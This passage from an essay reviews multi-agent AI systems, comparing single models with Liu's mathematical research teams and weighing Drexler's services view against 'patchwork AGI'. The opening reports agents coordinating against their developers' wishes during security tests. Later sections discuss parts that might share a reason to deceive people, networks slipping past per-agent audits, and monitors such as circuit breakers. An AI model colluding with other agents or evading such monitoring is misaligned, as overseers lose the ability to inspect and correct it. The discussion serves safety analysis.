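Kokotajlo thought that offering AI as a bounded service was a business decision that would soon change, and he was right about the direction. Companies now sell agents that work for hours, and one user can run dozens of copies at once. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that hundreds of its agents had coordinated during internal security tests in ways nobody had directed. This shows that groups of agents can work together against their developers' wishes, but it doesn't show that they share a lasting goal.

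Barnett's point about instructions has held up too. Two copies with the same training can have different information, different permissions and opposing jobs.

### One model as a research team

Liu's notes include several comparisons of a model working alone with the same model, or a closely related one, working in a team that Liu helped develop. The simplest team is Rethlas, which settled Anderson's question in commutative algebra. In it, one copy of a model writes a proof and another checks it. Danus and its successor, Pharos, are modeled on a research group.

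| Problem | Model alone | In a team |
|---|---|---|
| A question about algebraic groups | GPT-5.5 Pro: wrong proof | Rethlas with GPT-5.5: proof in 44 minutes |
| Whether certain polynomials have only real zeros | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra: incomplete | Rethlas with GPT-5.6 Sol: counterexample in 5 hours |
| A construction for matroids, which generalize linear independence | GPT-5.5 Pro: no solution | Danus with GPT-5.5: solution in about 5 days |
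| A new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture in geometry | GPT-6 Astra Pro with expert guidance: no solution | Pharos with GPT-6 Astra: proof in 20 hours |

In Danus, a main agent plans the work and assigns small problems to three to nine workers, but does no mathematics itself. The workers send their results to a verifier, which starts afresh each time and sees none of the reasoning that led to a result. Accepted results join a shared network of facts that the workers can build on. The software enforces these roles, so the main agent can't add facts, the workers can't approve them, and the verifier can't write to the group's shared notes.

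This is close to the organization Drexler recommends, and it seems to make copies check one another. Rethlas's own verifier rejected all three of its attempts at the matroid construction. Liu's fourth system, OSVerify, has one agent propose errors in a proof and another judge whether each error is real. It found a mistake in a number theory manuscript that had passed twelve rounds of checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra. OSVerify used GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than Astra, so the way it organized the work probably mattered more than the strength of its model.

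However, these were honest mistakes. Drexler's argument has to hold even if the parts share a reason to deceive people, and catching a faulty lemma is little evidence that it would. His safeguards also include training the parts differently. Danus had some of that variety because its main agent ran on Claude and its workers on GPT-5.5. Pharos looks like a set of services, with a planner, workers, verifiers and writers, but Liu describes it as rebuilt around GPT-6 Astra, so any blind spot in that model could affect every role.

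The comparisons probably exaggerate how much a team helps. Liu presents selected cases and acknowledges that the notes are biased toward the author's own research. The developers learned of the matroid construction when a colleague told them that GPT-5.5 Pro had failed to prove his results. Choosing problems that the single model has already failed on leaves out any that it could solve but the team could not.

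The teams also did far more work. Danus used seven workers for about 50 active hours and consulted GPT-5.5 Pro 13 times. Danus proved 3,157 intermediate facts, and its final proof needed 499 of them. Pharos proved 273 facts on the Hartshorne problem and needed only four. A fairer test would choose problems at random and give the single model the same budget.

These systems plan their own work, but they behave much like services once they have an answer. Danus stops after the verifier has accepted a proof of the original statement and a paper explaining it. In the polynomial case, people asked Rethlas about one conjecture, and it found a counterexample. The mathematicians, rather than Rethlas, recognized that the construction also cast doubt on a second, closely related conjecture, and they developed it into a method that disproved both. An agent with a broader aim might have kept exploring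 after it found the counterexample.

The division into roles may partly reflect the weaknesses of earlier models. In Danus, a worker spent around ten minutes on each small fact, while workers in Pharos spend one or two hours on harder ones. Pharos also dropped the separate expert that Danus consulted. Liu expects more of these aids to become unnecessary as models improve, but sees no obvious reason for separate roles and limited contexts to disappear. A task too long for one model's context will still need something outside the model to track it.

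### General intelligence without a general planner

All these systems have a component that plans or at least controls the work. The "patchwork AGI" described by Tomašev and colleagues is a network of narrower agents that doesn't require such a component. The agents could buy skills from one another even if nobody designed the whole network. General intelligence might develop gradually, or arrive suddenly when somebody introduces a better way to distribute tasks. Standard formats for communication between agents would make either outcome more likely.

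People could be parts of the network too. If the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs, such as physical work, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the result as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also argue that systems of agents are a likely route to general intelligence, because such systems can divide a task and send each piece to a suitable agent. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best on every conceivable problem. But a team of agents is also a learning method in this sense, so the theorem alone doesn't show that teams are better. The argument depends on whether real problems divide cleanly, which Ngo doubted.

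Tomašev and colleagues would identify a patchwork AGI by looking for a network that regularly solves problems none of its members can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects. Danus may regularly solve such problems in mathematics, but its workers are copies of a model that was already broad, so it is poor evidence that generality can emerge from narrow parts.

If it did emerge that way, Drexler would be right that general capability can belong to a collection instead of any one member. But his safety argument would be weaker, because a network can have open-ended effects even when every member has a bounded task. A company can pursue aims that none of its employees has, and Tomašev and colleagues think networks of AI agents could become "group agents" in the same way. The general-agent picture would then be wrong that one broadly capable model is needed, but right that something would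 plan and act like a single agent.

Such a network would also be hard to inspect. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a study of institutions for autonomous agent economies, considers an architecture that monitors individual agents and interactions between pairs of them. Every agent could pass its own safety audit while the group had abilities that no audit covered. There might also be nobody able to stop the network, so Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic "circuit breakers", like those on stock exchanges, to slow or halt activity when it rises abnormally fast. They also propose monitoring for clusters of agents that work together unusually closely.

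Despite these problems, they think a network may be easier to govern than one very capable model, because overseers can regulate the messages between agents more easily than the processes inside a neural network. That advantage may not last if, as Drexler expects in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, models stop communicating in text and instead exchange vectors, which people can't read directly.
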